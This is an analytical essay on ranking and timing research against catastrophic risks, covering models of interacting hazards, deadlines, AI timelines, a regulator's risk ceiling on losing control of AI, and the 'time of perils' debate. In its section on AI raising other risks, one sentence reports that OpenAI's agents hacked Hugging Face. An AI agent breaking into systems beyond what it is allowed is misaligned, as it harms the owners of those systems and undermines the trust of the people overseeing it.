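In the 2015 model, society commits to a project once and pays for it through a permanent tax. In *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats* (Tsur and Zemel, 2016), society can adjust its spending continuously. Each hazard rate depends on a stock that builds up over time, such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. The stock could also be medical knowledge, which lowers the hazard as it grows, so this model is closer to research funding than the 2015 model is.

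For a single threat from pollution, the best long-run policy is to eliminate the hazard, reduce it partly or ignore it. Let *e* be the share of income that stopping all emissions would cost, *r* the discount rate and *d* the share of the pollution that decays each year. If each strike halves the value of consumption, eliminating the hazard is best when its yearly probability, left unchecked, would be at least

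*e* × *r* × (*r* + *d*) ÷ [*d* × (1 − *e*)]

If *e* is 10%, *r* is 3% and *d* is 2%, the threshold is about 0.83% a year. Society should ignore the threat below about 0.55% a year and partly reduce it between about 0.55% and 0.83%.

A second threat that also halves consumption, has a 1% chance of striking each year and cannot be reduced has the same effect in Tsur and Zemel's equations as lowering the discount rate by one percentage point. The threshold for eliminating the first threat falls to about 0.44%, so background risk again strengthens the case for acting. But the threats in this model compete for the same income and do not otherwise affect one another. Tsur and Zemel assume that they strike independently, and reducing one leaves the hazard rates of the others unchanged.

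Some climate models drop that assumption. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, changes in a way that is very hard to reverse, and crossing one can make it easier to cross another. Suppose one tipping point has a 20% chance of being crossed this century, and a second has a 30% chance if the first is crossed and a 10% chance if it isn't. The second's overall chance is then 14%. Preventing the first lowers that to 10%, so if the two are equally harmful, preventing the first is worth 20% more than its own expected damage. Preventing the second has no added benefit because it doesn't change the chance of crossing the first.

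*Economics of Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger, 2016) adds three interacting tipping points to a model of the climate and the economy. Including them nearly doubles today's optimal carbon tax and lowers peak warming under the best policy by about 1°C. *Risk of Multiple Interacting Tipping Points Should Encourage Rapid CO2 Emission Reduction* (Yongyang Cai, Timothy Lenton and Thomas Lontzek, 2016) models five tipping points, whose probabilities and interactions are based on a survey of experts. Including these raises the optimal carbon price from $15 to $116 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

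Interaction explains only part of these increases. Both come from comparing a world that has tipping points with one that has none, and the eightfold rise also reflects a change in how the model treats policymakers' attitudes to risk. Because a carbon price acts on all the tipping points at once, the studies show how much interacting risks can add to the case for one broad policy, but not how to rank separate projects.

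### When nobody survives

Martin and Pindyck leave nuclear war and asteroid impacts out of their seven catastrophes, and their method would not work for extinction. If η is 1 or more, the loss from consumption falling to zero is infinite, so society would pay almost anything to avoid even the smallest chance of it.

A second survivable disaster raises the value of averting the first, because the survivors would be poorer. But a second extinction risk lowers the value of averting the first, because some of the people saved would die anyway, as in the earlier example of the pandemic and the nuclear winter. In Martin and Pindyck's model, projects against survivable catastrophes therefore tend to be substitutes, while projects against independent extinction risks are complements. A funder who is unsure whether anyone would survive doesn't know which effect is stronger.

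### What this means for small research budgets

Martin and Pindyck say that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning works when projects are very small relative to the economy and there are not too many of them. Research easily meets that condition. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety, on track for more than $1 billion this year, is about 0.001% of a world economy of over $100 trillion, too little to make anyone noticeably poorer. The same reasoning applies to the working paper's example with three catastrophes, where society should avert all three if every cost and benefit is small enough.

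The higher hurdle would rarely rule out a cheap project with very large benefits. Averting all seven catastrophes has a total *B* of about 0.5 when η is 2 and 4.4 when η is 4, so no project has to return more than about 5.4 times its cost. Advocates of research on catastrophic risks usually claim returns far above that.

When costs are negligible, wellbeing depends only on the sum of the benefits, so a funder with a fixed budget should rank projects by *B* per dollar. A catastrophe's *B* is proportional to its arrival rate times the average harm of a strike, and the other catastrophes raise or lower every *B* by the same factor. The three-factor score therefore ranks survivable, independent catastrophes roughly correctly for a small funder, provided that importance includes risk aversion.

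Even when a foundation's grants are tiny relative to the economy, choosing projects by benefit per dollar can give a worse result if the grants can't be divided. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and three possible projects. One costs $6 million and brings 7 units of benefit, while the other two cost $5 million each and bring 5 units each. The first has the highest benefit per dollar, but funding it leaves too little for either of the others. Funding the other two brings 10 units instead of 7. The foundation should therefore compare the sets of projects it can afford.

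A cheap study may be useful only if governments later pay for an expensive programme. In the example of seven catastrophes with η at 4, research that cut the cost of averting pandemics from 2% of consumption to 1.5% would save money, because society ought to avert pandemics at either cost. But if society could only avert bioterrorism completely or not at all, research that cut the cost of doing so from 3% to 2.5% would achieve nothing, because bioterrorism would still be outside the best set. The cost would have to fall below about 1.9% before society should pay for the programme. A funder who looked at bioterrorism alone would see a benefit of 7.9% and a cost of 3%, and would assume that governments ought to act on the research already.

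## Funding first the risks with the nearest deadline

Research that takes five years cannot prevent a catastrophe that happens in three. How much harm a shorter delay does depends on the kind of risk.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. A large asteroid could hit the Earth in any year until people learn to deflect one, so waiting twice as long carries about twice the risk. Humanity runs a step risk only once, at a transition. If the main danger from a very powerful AI system comes when a company first switches it on, delaying that moment does not by itself make it safer. A window of vulnerability is a period of unusually high risk, after which the risk falls. An example would be the years after a small group can first build a pandemic virus but before vaccines and air filters can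 stop one.

One technology can carry both state and step risk, as AI development does in Gan's (2026) model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In that model, each month of running a powerful AI system adds state risk, and each advance to a stronger system adds step risk. Spreading the same progress over more months increases the state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged.

### An ordering rule for constant hazards

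Suppose a funder can pay for only one research programme at a time, and each programme removes its risk completely on the day it finishes. Risk 1 has a hazard rate of *h*₁ per year and its programme takes *t*₁ years. Risk 2 has a hazard rate of *h*₂ and takes *t*₂ years. If the funder starts with risk 1, that risk lasts *t*₁ years and risk 2 lasts until both programmes have finished. The accumulated risk is

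*h*₁*t*₁ + *h*₂(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

Starting with risk 2 gives *h*₂*t*₂ + *h*₁(*t*₁ + *t*₂). Both totals contain *h*₁*t*₁ and *h*₂*t*₂, so they differ only in the hazard that builds up while one risk waits for research on the other to finish. This is *h*₂*t*₁ if risk 1 goes first and *h*₁*t*₂ if risk 2 does. Risk 1 should therefore go first if *h*₁/*t*₁ is greater than *h*₂/*t*₂, which means the funder should start with the programme that removes the most hazard per year of research.

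Suppose risk 1 has a hazard of 0.2% a year and takes four years to solve, while risk 2 has a hazard of 0.12% a year and takes two. Dividing each hazard by the years needed gives 0.05 for risk 1 and 0.06 for risk 2, so risk 2 should go first even though its annual hazard is lower. The total risk is (0.12 × 2) + (0.2 × 6) = 1.44 percentage points if risk 2 goes first, compared with (0.2 × 4) + (0.12 × 6) = 1.52 if risk 1 does.

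Factories use the same formula, called Smith's rule, to decide which job to put on a machine first. It works for any number of programmes, because any list that breaks the rule has two adjacent programmes that the funder could swap to lower the total. It is also an index rule, meaning that each programme's score depends only on that programme. If the funder's money arrives at a steady rate, every year of research costs the same, so the rule gives the same order as ranking by risk removed per dollar.

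Splitting the money evenly between the two programmes would be worse than either order. At half speed, the programme on risk 2 would finish after four years instead of two, and the one on risk 1 would still finish after six, for a total of 1.68 points. This assumes that doubling the money doubles the speed of research. If extra money speeds research up only a little, running both programmes at once makes more sense. The rule also assumes that the hazards are small enough to add up and that neither programme changes the other risk.

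### Adding a deadline

Now suppose that risk 2 is a step risk, with a 3% chance of catastrophe on a known date. Research on it still takes two years. The best order depends heavily on the date:

| Form of risk 2 | Points of risk if risk 1 goes first | Points of risk if risk 2 goes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% a year, as before | 1.52 | 1.44 |
| 3% step at the end of year 1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 3% step at the end of year 5 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
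| 3% step at the end of year 6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Window of 0.3% a year, from now until year 10 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Window of 0.3% a year, from year 6 until year 16 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

If the step comes at the end of year 5, the funder must fund research on risk 2 first, because it would otherwise finish a year too late. If the step comes at the end of year 6, there is time for both, and risk 1 should go first because it is already doing harm. If the step comes at the end of year 1, research on risk 2 can't finish in time, so the funder should fund research on risk 1, even though risk 2 is much larger and has the nearest deadline.

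The two windows carry the same total risk as the step, but research that arrives partway through a window still prevents the risk that remains in it. Delaying the research loses none of this benefit until the window opens. A funder therefore needs to know how much risk will accumulate during the delay, which can differ greatly from what the risk's average over the century would suggest.

In practice nobody knows the date of a step. Suppose it is equally likely to come in any of the next 30 years. The step then works like a hazard of 0.1% a year, and the rule ranks the two risks equally, because 0.1 ÷ 2 equals 0.2 ÷ 4. If the period is 20 years instead, risk 2 should be funded first, and if it is 50 years, risk 1 should.

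For other patterns of uncertainty, the choice depends on the chance that the step comes between the end of year 2 and the end of year 6, when research on risk 2 would be ready only if it had been done first. Starting with risk 2 loses 0.4 points by leaving risk 1 in place for two more years, and saves 3 points if the step comes in that gap, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that is above about 13%. A funder who believes the step is probably decades away can therefore still be right to fund research on risk 2 first.

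### Reasons to wait and reasons to start early

These calculations assume that a year of research achieves the same amount whenever it happens. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord argues that the value of a year's work can vary about tenfold depending on when it is done.

Ord's reason for waiting is that people see distant threats less clearly (nearsightedness). Someone who spent a decade making self-improving AI safer might learn that another risk mattered more, that a different part of the AI problem was the critical one, or that the AI industry would have done the work anyway. Later researchers also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

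Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. One is course setting, which means checking whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction, because an earlier correction helps for longer. Another is self-improvement, such as training people or making an organisation more stable. A third is growth. Money can earn interest and new supporters can recruit others, so an early hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord warned that fast growth can also change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

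He also mentioned serial depth. Some research has to happen in stages, each building on the one before, so ten times as many people can't do it in a tenth of the time. He was least sure about this factor. Examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, and he did not know how to weigh this against the danger of working on the wrong problem.

Ord concluded that people should spend more of the following decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, or that makes a subject respectable enough to attract many more academics.

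In a 2015 article on allocating risk mitigation across time, Cotton-Barratt argued that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and to work on risks that might come early. His reasons were that nobody knows when the risks will arrive, that extra work has diminishing returns, and that more people will probably work on the later risks.

A small example with logarithmic returns shows how these reasons combine. Suppose there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives in five years, by which time the world will have spent $5 billion on making it safe, and a 90% chance that it arrives in 25 years, after $200 billion of spending. If AI is equally dangerous in both cases, the value of an extra dollar for each case is proportional to the probability of that case divided by the total spent by then. This is 0.10 ÷ 5 = 0.02 for early arrival and 0.90 ÷ 200 = 0.0045 for late arrival.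 Although late arrival is nine times as likely, a dollar for research that helps only if AI comes early is worth over four times as much as a dollar for research that helps only if it comes late.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. If AI arrives in five years, researchers working on it today are close to the threat, so the difficulty of foreseeing distant problems matters little. If it arrives in 25 years, today's specific research may be useless, but people trained now will still be able to help. A funder could reasonably pay for direct research in case AI arrives early, and for general skills and institutions in case it arrives late.

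### How long the deadline for AI may be

When Ord advised waiting, he expected most of the risk from AI to come 25 to 35 years later. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The leading researchers in the survey gave the same chance by 2050.

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, Ord gives 2038 as his own median date for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. That date is now only twelve years away. It is close to the survey's 2040, although the survey used a different definition. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

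Other forecasts vary widely. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median forecast of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has given a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The average forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over a five-year period.

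Ord argues that such persistent disagreement among informed people is a reason to spread one's probabilities widely. He also warns against planning for a single year. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely year but gives only a 27% chance that this kind of AI will exist by then.

A funder can use a forecast like this to discount slow research. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results, such as writing a book, keeps about 80% of its value. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a project finishing in January 2033 has only a 37% chance of being in time, so it would need to be about 2.7 times as valuable as one that produced results immediately. Even that requirement is not very demanding, since founding a research field or training students can have far larger effects than a quick project.

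Ord guesses that if somebody's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still their best option about half the time after accounting for AI's arrival. This calculation leaves out how neglected the work is, which he says can matter more than the chance of being too late. AI safety and governance will probably have more funding later, which makes direct work now more valuable.

He recommends that governments, universities and civil society do more to prepare for AI arriving early. People who already specialise in AI risk may have focused too much on early arrival and neglected slower projects. If AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field, the United States will have had at least one new president, and China may have built its own chip industry. Research closely tied to today's companies and laws would then lose much of its value.

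### Can the research finish in time?

Gan's model can be used to check whether a deadline leaves enough time. In the model, a regulator promises that the monthly hazard of losing control of the leading company's AI will stay below a ceiling. The regulator also promises that no stage of the company's development will arrive more than a year late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake it.

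The period runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, so with the permitted delay the company has 30 months. Without safety research, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the research must halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the research needs at least 17.2 months.

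That fits within 30 months only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Below that level, the company can't keep both promises on any schedule. The required productivity is actually higher, because the company also needs computing power to develop its systems. Gan finds a plan that works at 69% of the assumed productivity, in which the company spends the first year entirely on safety and then develops AI at the original pace. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so matching that pace takes one-eighth of it instead of half, and the company can use the rest for more safety research.

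At that lower productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed and the assumed productivity. Customers lose about 13% of the value they would have received from the company's services over five years.

The figures illustrate the method and are not estimates. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, while surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10% for similar outcomes. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. But a funder with even a rough idea of how long the necessary research would take could tell whether to pay for it or for ways to move the deadline. In the earlier example, delaying a 3% step from year 5 to year 6 would leave time for both programmes and lower the total from 1.2 points to 0.8. Delay would be less attractive if the state risk during the wait were high.

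Gan's model also contains a version of Ord's nearsightedness. Later safety research may be more productive because researchers can study stronger AI systems, but waiting leaves the earlier systems unprotected. In the full-speed scenario, three-quarters of the accumulated hazard comes in the last 3 of the 18 months, so research that starts late can still matter if it finishes in time.

### Why later dangers lower the value of surviving now

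Meeting one risk's deadline is worth less if another risk's deadline follows. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) turns this into a general objection to the idea that reducing existential risk has enormous value. He extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*.

Let *v* be the value of a century and *r* the risk that humanity does not survive it. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v* and then faces a future like the one it faced before. The value of the future, *W*, is therefore (1 − *r*) × (*v* + *W*), which gives *W* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

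Surviving this century is worth *v* + *W*, or *v*/*r*. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so it is worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. The risk cancels out, so cutting it by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century's value whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Removing one percentage point is worth only a tenth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%, because the people it saves can expect a much shorter future.

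The result changes if the danger is a passing window, which Thorstad calls the time of perils. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for *N* centuries and then falls permanently. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of his argument, gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in centuries:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
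| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing a near-term risk has very high value only if the period of danger is short and the world afterwards is very safe. For example, someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and good prospects afterwards, should do a great deal to stay alive. If the same daily danger lasted all year, survival would be close to impossible, and enjoying the time left would make more sense.

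The effect can be large for particular projects. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, revisits an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme that would reduce biological extinction risk by 1%. On one set of assumptions, the original estimate was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a total extinction risk of 20% in every century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. If the programme reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100. A 20% risk from other causes removed only a fifth of a project's value in the earlier examples of overlap, but it removes nearly all of the value when it recurs every century.

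However, the objection changes little for a funder choosing between extinction risks. If an asteroid and a pandemic both threaten this century, a dangerous future lowers the value of preventing either one by the same factor. Similarly, if two centuries are equally dangerous, removing a percentage point of risk from either one raises the chance of surviving both by the same amount. The near danger should still usually come first because work on the later one can wait.

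The dispute does affect how extinction compares with disasters that humanity would survive. Suppose such a disaster would destroy half the value of one century. If the extinction risk stays at 20% per century, extinction now would destroy five centuries of value, or ten times as much. If the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, extinction now would destroy 1,000 centuries of value, or 2,000 times as much. If the risk stays high, a funder might therefore put research on a fairly likely famine or war ahead of research on an unlikely cause of extinction.

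Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Some hope that humanity will become wiser, but he thinks their argument lacks detail. Greater unity between countries, for example, would make governments count the harm to everyone instead of only to their own citizens. This could make safety at most about twenty times as important to a country with 5% of the world's population, and he thinks the risk needs to fall by far more. He does not address the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, which is the main reason many people who put AI first expect a short window.

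In a 2014 essay, Ord called it quite plausible that the 22nd century held more existential risk than the 21st, which fits Thorstad's doubts. Even so, a second dangerous century weakens the case for acting now only modestly. In Thorstad's model, a 20% risk in each of two centuries, instead of in just one, lowers the value of the project by about a fifth, provided the world is safe afterwards.

### Whether growth can end the dangerous period

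The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, offers a reason to expect the danger to pass. It starts with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain eventually, however fast technology advances. If it does fall, faster progress is safer because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology.

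Suppose technology has to pass through a dangerous stage that takes 100 years at today's pace, with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. Humanity has an 82% chance of getting through. At twice the pace, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 90%. Stopping partway would be the worst choice, because if the yearly risk stays constant, catastrophe eventually becomes nearly certain. Returning to the technology of 1924 would also prolong the danger, since the world would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

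This does not explain why the hazard should fall. To explain the fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety. In an invented case that fits their formula, doubling technology doubles both potential consumption and the hazard, and the hazard is also proportional to the square of the share of potential consumption that people use. If technology doubles and people start giving up 30% of their potential consumption, the hazard returns to about its old level and they still consume 40% more than before.

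Richer people have more reason to accept this bargain, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The hazard can therefore rise and then fall, as some kinds of pollution do when countries grow richer. The authors call this an existential risk Kuznets curve. Martin and Pindyck's model has no such effect, because each catastrophe destroys only a share of what people have.

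Faster technological progress helps less with step risks. If each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, running the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, and stopping before the most dangerous ones would be safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* finds that a good policy response makes it more likely that faster progress reduces this kind of risk too, but whether it does still depends on the details. The December 2025 version, which has the same title, concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

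Thorstad criticised an earlier model by Aschenbrenner for treating consumption, rather than technology, as the source of danger. The newer model makes technology the source and is presented as an answer to that criticism. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the curve depends on sensible policy, while each country gains by leaving safety to others and elections reward quick results. If philanthropists can find cheap, neglected ways to reduce extinction risk, that is some evidence that policy is far from the best available. Risk could also fall too slowly for the curve to help. If the danger lasts ten centuries, most of the value in Thorstad's table is lost.

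The result applies to speeding up all technology together, so it doesn't mean that a foundation should fund growth before research on particular risks. The paper notes that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research. In another of its examples, defences improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero.

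### Forecasts of a biological window

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) worries about that kind of mismatch in biology, where faster science could let terrorists build new viruses before AI or another technology provides a defence. He calls the resulting period a time of perils, but he means only biological dangers.

His main evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, held in 2022 with 170 participants. Half were subject experts and half were superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term questions. They estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The experts' median was 1.22% by the end of 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.25%, 1.5% and 4%. Converting these figures into approximate yearly hazards gives:

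| | Until 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.15% | 0.36% | 0.05% |
| Superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.05% |

The experts' answers imply a hazard that more than doubles after 2030 and then falls to about a seventh of its peak. The superforecasters' answers imply a rise but hardly any fall. The experts' pattern calls for caution because their answers about natural pandemics also imply a threefold drop after 2050. Part of the decline may therefore come from expected progress in medicine, or from difficulty scaling answers up to longer periods. In addition, most pandemics that kill 1% of humanity would be far from existential.

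The groups disagree much more about extinction. Clancy estimates that the experts' yearly probability of human extinction is about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, someone who accepts the experts' figures and values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to go faster. With the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards, the future would have to be worth far more to justify the same caution.

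For a foundation deciding when to start research on engineered pandemics, the risk added by a delay depends on whose forecasts it uses. If a programme could remove the whole hazard but finished at the end of 2036 instead of 2030, the delay would add about 2.1 percentage points of risk by the experts' median forecasts and about 0.4 by the superforecasters'.

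## Funding first the risk whose solution changes the others

A delay in pandemic research does less harm if another research programme lowers the risk of a pandemic in the meantime. A funder could therefore rank each risk partly by how solving it would affect the others. Advanced AI is the usual candidate for first place, because a safe and very capable system might help people prevent pandemics, wars and accidents involving new technologies.

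### Adding spillovers to the ordering rule

If programmes have no side effects, the funder should start with the one that removes the most hazard per year of research. Now suppose that finishing programme 1 also cuts the hazard of risk 2 by a fraction *k*. If programme 1 goes first, the accumulated risk is

*h*₁*t*₁ + *h*₂*t*₁ + (1 − *k*)*h*₂*t*₂

If programme 2 goes first, the total is still *h*₂*t*₂ + *h*₁(*t*₁ + *t*₂), because risk 2 has already gone by the time programme 1 finishes. Programme 1 should therefore go first if

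(*h*₁ + *kh*₂)/*t*₁ > *h*₂/*t*₂

Programme 1 gets credit for the hazard it removes directly and for the part of risk 2 that it removes as a side effect. In the earlier example (0.2% a year and four years of research for risk 1, 0.12% and two years for risk 2), programme 2 has a score of 0.06, and programme 1's score now depends on *k*:

| Effect of programme 1 on risk 2 | Programme 1's score | Points of risk if programme 1 goes first | Points of risk if programme 2 goes first |
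|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it (*k* = 0.5) | 0.065 | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| Cuts it by a third | 0.060 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| None | 0.050 | 1.52 | 1.44 |
| Raises it by half (*k* = −0.5) | 0.035 | 1.64 | 1.44 |

A negative *k* makes programme 1 a worse choice to fund first. If its results would also help people design viruses, the funder should support research on the virus risk first.

With more programmes, spillovers can change the whole order. For example, a third risk might have a hazard of 0.11% a year and a two-year programme, giving that programme a score of 0.055. Without spillovers, the best order is 2, 3, 1. If programme 1 halves risk 2, the best order is the reverse, 1, 3, 2, which gives a total of 2.18 points instead of 2.28. Programme 2 drops to last place because its score falls to 0.03 once programme 1 is finished. The best order no longer follows an index rule, because a programme's score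 depends on which others the funder has already completed.

The credit also starts only when the spillover begins. AI safety research does not by itself prevent pandemics, but a safe superintelligence might once somebody builds it. If building it takes twelve years and both research programmes would finish within six, pandemic research will have removed the risk before AI can help, so *k* is effectively zero.

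### The case for superintelligence before other dangerous technologies

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. He argues that if people can build one, they probably will eventually, so humanity will have to face the risks of doing so at some point. A superintelligence could help with other dangers, such as war or terrorism using advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). Humanity may therefore avoid the nanotechnology risk if superintelligence comes first, but has to survive both risks if nanotechnology does. Bostrom concludes that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, seems to minimise the overall risk.

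Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 5%. The total risk is 10% if superintelligence comes first and removes the risk from nanotechnology, and 14.5% if nanotechnology comes first. Developing superintelligence first therefore lowers the total by 4.5 points, so hurrying it is worthwhile only if that adds less than 4.5 points to the risk from superintelligence.

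Bostrom had argued similarly in 2002 that superintelligence would shorten the time between the arrival of dangerous self-replicating machines and adequate defences. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) replies that this is not at all obvious, because superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He also notes that around 2002 more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about superintelligence, and that the reverse is now true. Judgements about which technology should protect against which may therefore depend partly on what people fear at the time.

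A foundation has little control over when superintelligence arrives, so most of its case for funding AI safety first is that a safe superintelligence would make other work less valuable, rather than that it would make AI safety more valuable. Suppose engineered pandemics have a hazard of 0.1% a year, and a three-year research programme could remove it. Without AI, the programme would cut the risk over a century by 9.7 percentage points. If a safe superintelligence will remove the hazard after ten years anyway, the programme cuts the risk by only 0.7 points. Surviving the arrival of AI also becomes worth about 10% more, because the survivors no longer face the 9 points of pandemic risk from the remaining 90 years.

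### How much a year of delay is worth

Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares what humanity would gain and lose by delaying superintelligence for a year. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, the problem would take about 50 years to solve.

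How much risk waiting adds depends on which other risks he counts. Using Ord's estimates, he puts all natural risks together at about 0.0001% a year. Adding nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics brings the total to about 0.003%. At that level, a year of alignment research would remove about 300 times as much risk as the delay adds. If these were the only other risks, he thinks humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much danger.

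Risks from other new technologies are a much stronger reason to develop AI quickly. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other and unforeseen risks from human activity total about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese says that faster AI development might reduce total risk if these other risks are larger than the AI risk or are growing. But faster development also leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit.

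Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.08 percentage points a year, so one point of progress on alignment would still outweigh it by about twelve to one. McAleese considers estimates acceptable if they are within a factor of ten of the truth. With an error that large, the comparison with natural risks and nuclear war would easily hold, but this one barely would. It would fail if the danger were concentrated in the next few years, for example because somebody was about to develop a self-replicating machine.

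Delay could also make AI more dangerous. If computer hardware keeps getting cheaper while development of superintelligence stands still, many small groups may eventually be able to build a superintelligence, including groups with no safety team. A war during the delay could end cooperation between countries. But delay could also help if genetic engineering produces more capable researchers, who might contribute more to alignment than to building AI. Given this uncertainty, McAleese recommends actions likely to help whether AI comes early or late. He counts AI safety research among them, but not speeding up AI.

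### AI may raise the other risks before it lowers them

A superintelligence that could prevent pandemics would come after many weaker systems that can't, and some of those may help attackers. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, warns that AI-supported genomics and laboratory automation may make dangerous biology accessible to far more people willing to use it unsafely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that in early 2023 the best language models did little better than random guessing on science questions that require a lot of reasoning, and that the best models now outscore experts with PhDs. Test scores don't show that a model could guide someone through making a virus, but the same knowledge is useful for designing vaccines and weapons. AI has already caused harm in computer security, where OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

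The nuclear risk could rise even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence might develop weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. A rival government that expected to be disarmed might attack first, and 80,000 Hours fears Russia could do so.

Suppose AI tools raise the pandemic hazard from 0.1% to 0.4% a year for ten years, after which a safe superintelligence removes it. The total risk over the century falls from 10 percentage points to 4, so AI makes the world safer overall. But the risk in the next decade rises from 1 point to 4. The three-year research programme now prevents 2.8 points of risk. That is less than the 9.7 it would prevent in a world without AI, but four times the 0.7 it would prevent if superintelligence arrived without AI tools raising the hazard first. Each year of delay reduces the benefit by 0.4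 points instead of 0.1. Someone who expects superintelligence to solve the problem eventually should therefore still fund fast pandemic research early, but not any programme that would take more than ten years.

Even aligned superintelligence might not solve everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rejects the common view that once people have aligned AI, they can use it to solve all their other problems. AI that could replace human researchers would probably speed up technological progress in general, and several new dangers might then arrive within a few years of one another. Sandberg adds that even a superintelligence may be unable to handle some risks. Humans are superintelligent compared with most animals, yet their own inventions often surprise them.

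### Reducing other risks to buy time for AI safety

Reducing other risks can also help with AI risk. McAleese points out that lowering other existential risks might let humanity safely delay superintelligence if alignment turned out to need more time.

Suppose building superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk, and each year of waiting removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Other dangers add 1 point a year until superintelligence arrives and nothing afterwards. The first year of waiting removes 2 points of AI risk, but the eighth would remove less than the 1 point that other dangers add, so the best policy is to wait seven years. The total risk is then about 16.6%, with 9.6 points from AI and 7 from other dangers.

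If research halves the other dangers to 0.5 points a year, waiting seven years gives a total of 13.1 points. But the best wait is now fourteen years, which lowers the total to 11.6. Of the 5 points saved, 3.5 come directly from the research and 1.5 from the extra time for AI safety. A funder who counted only the direct reduction in risk would miss almost a third of the research's value. The extra 1.5 points depend on governments or companies being able to delay AI. If they can't, the research is still worth doing for the other 3.5.

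*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes a related reason to expand a technology slowly. In its mathematical model, a harmful technology becomes harmless at some rate as people develop laws, institutions and technical fixes, and that rate may be lower when the technology is already in use on a large scale. Keeping the scale small for longer gives these measures more time to work and people more time to learn whether the technology is harmful.

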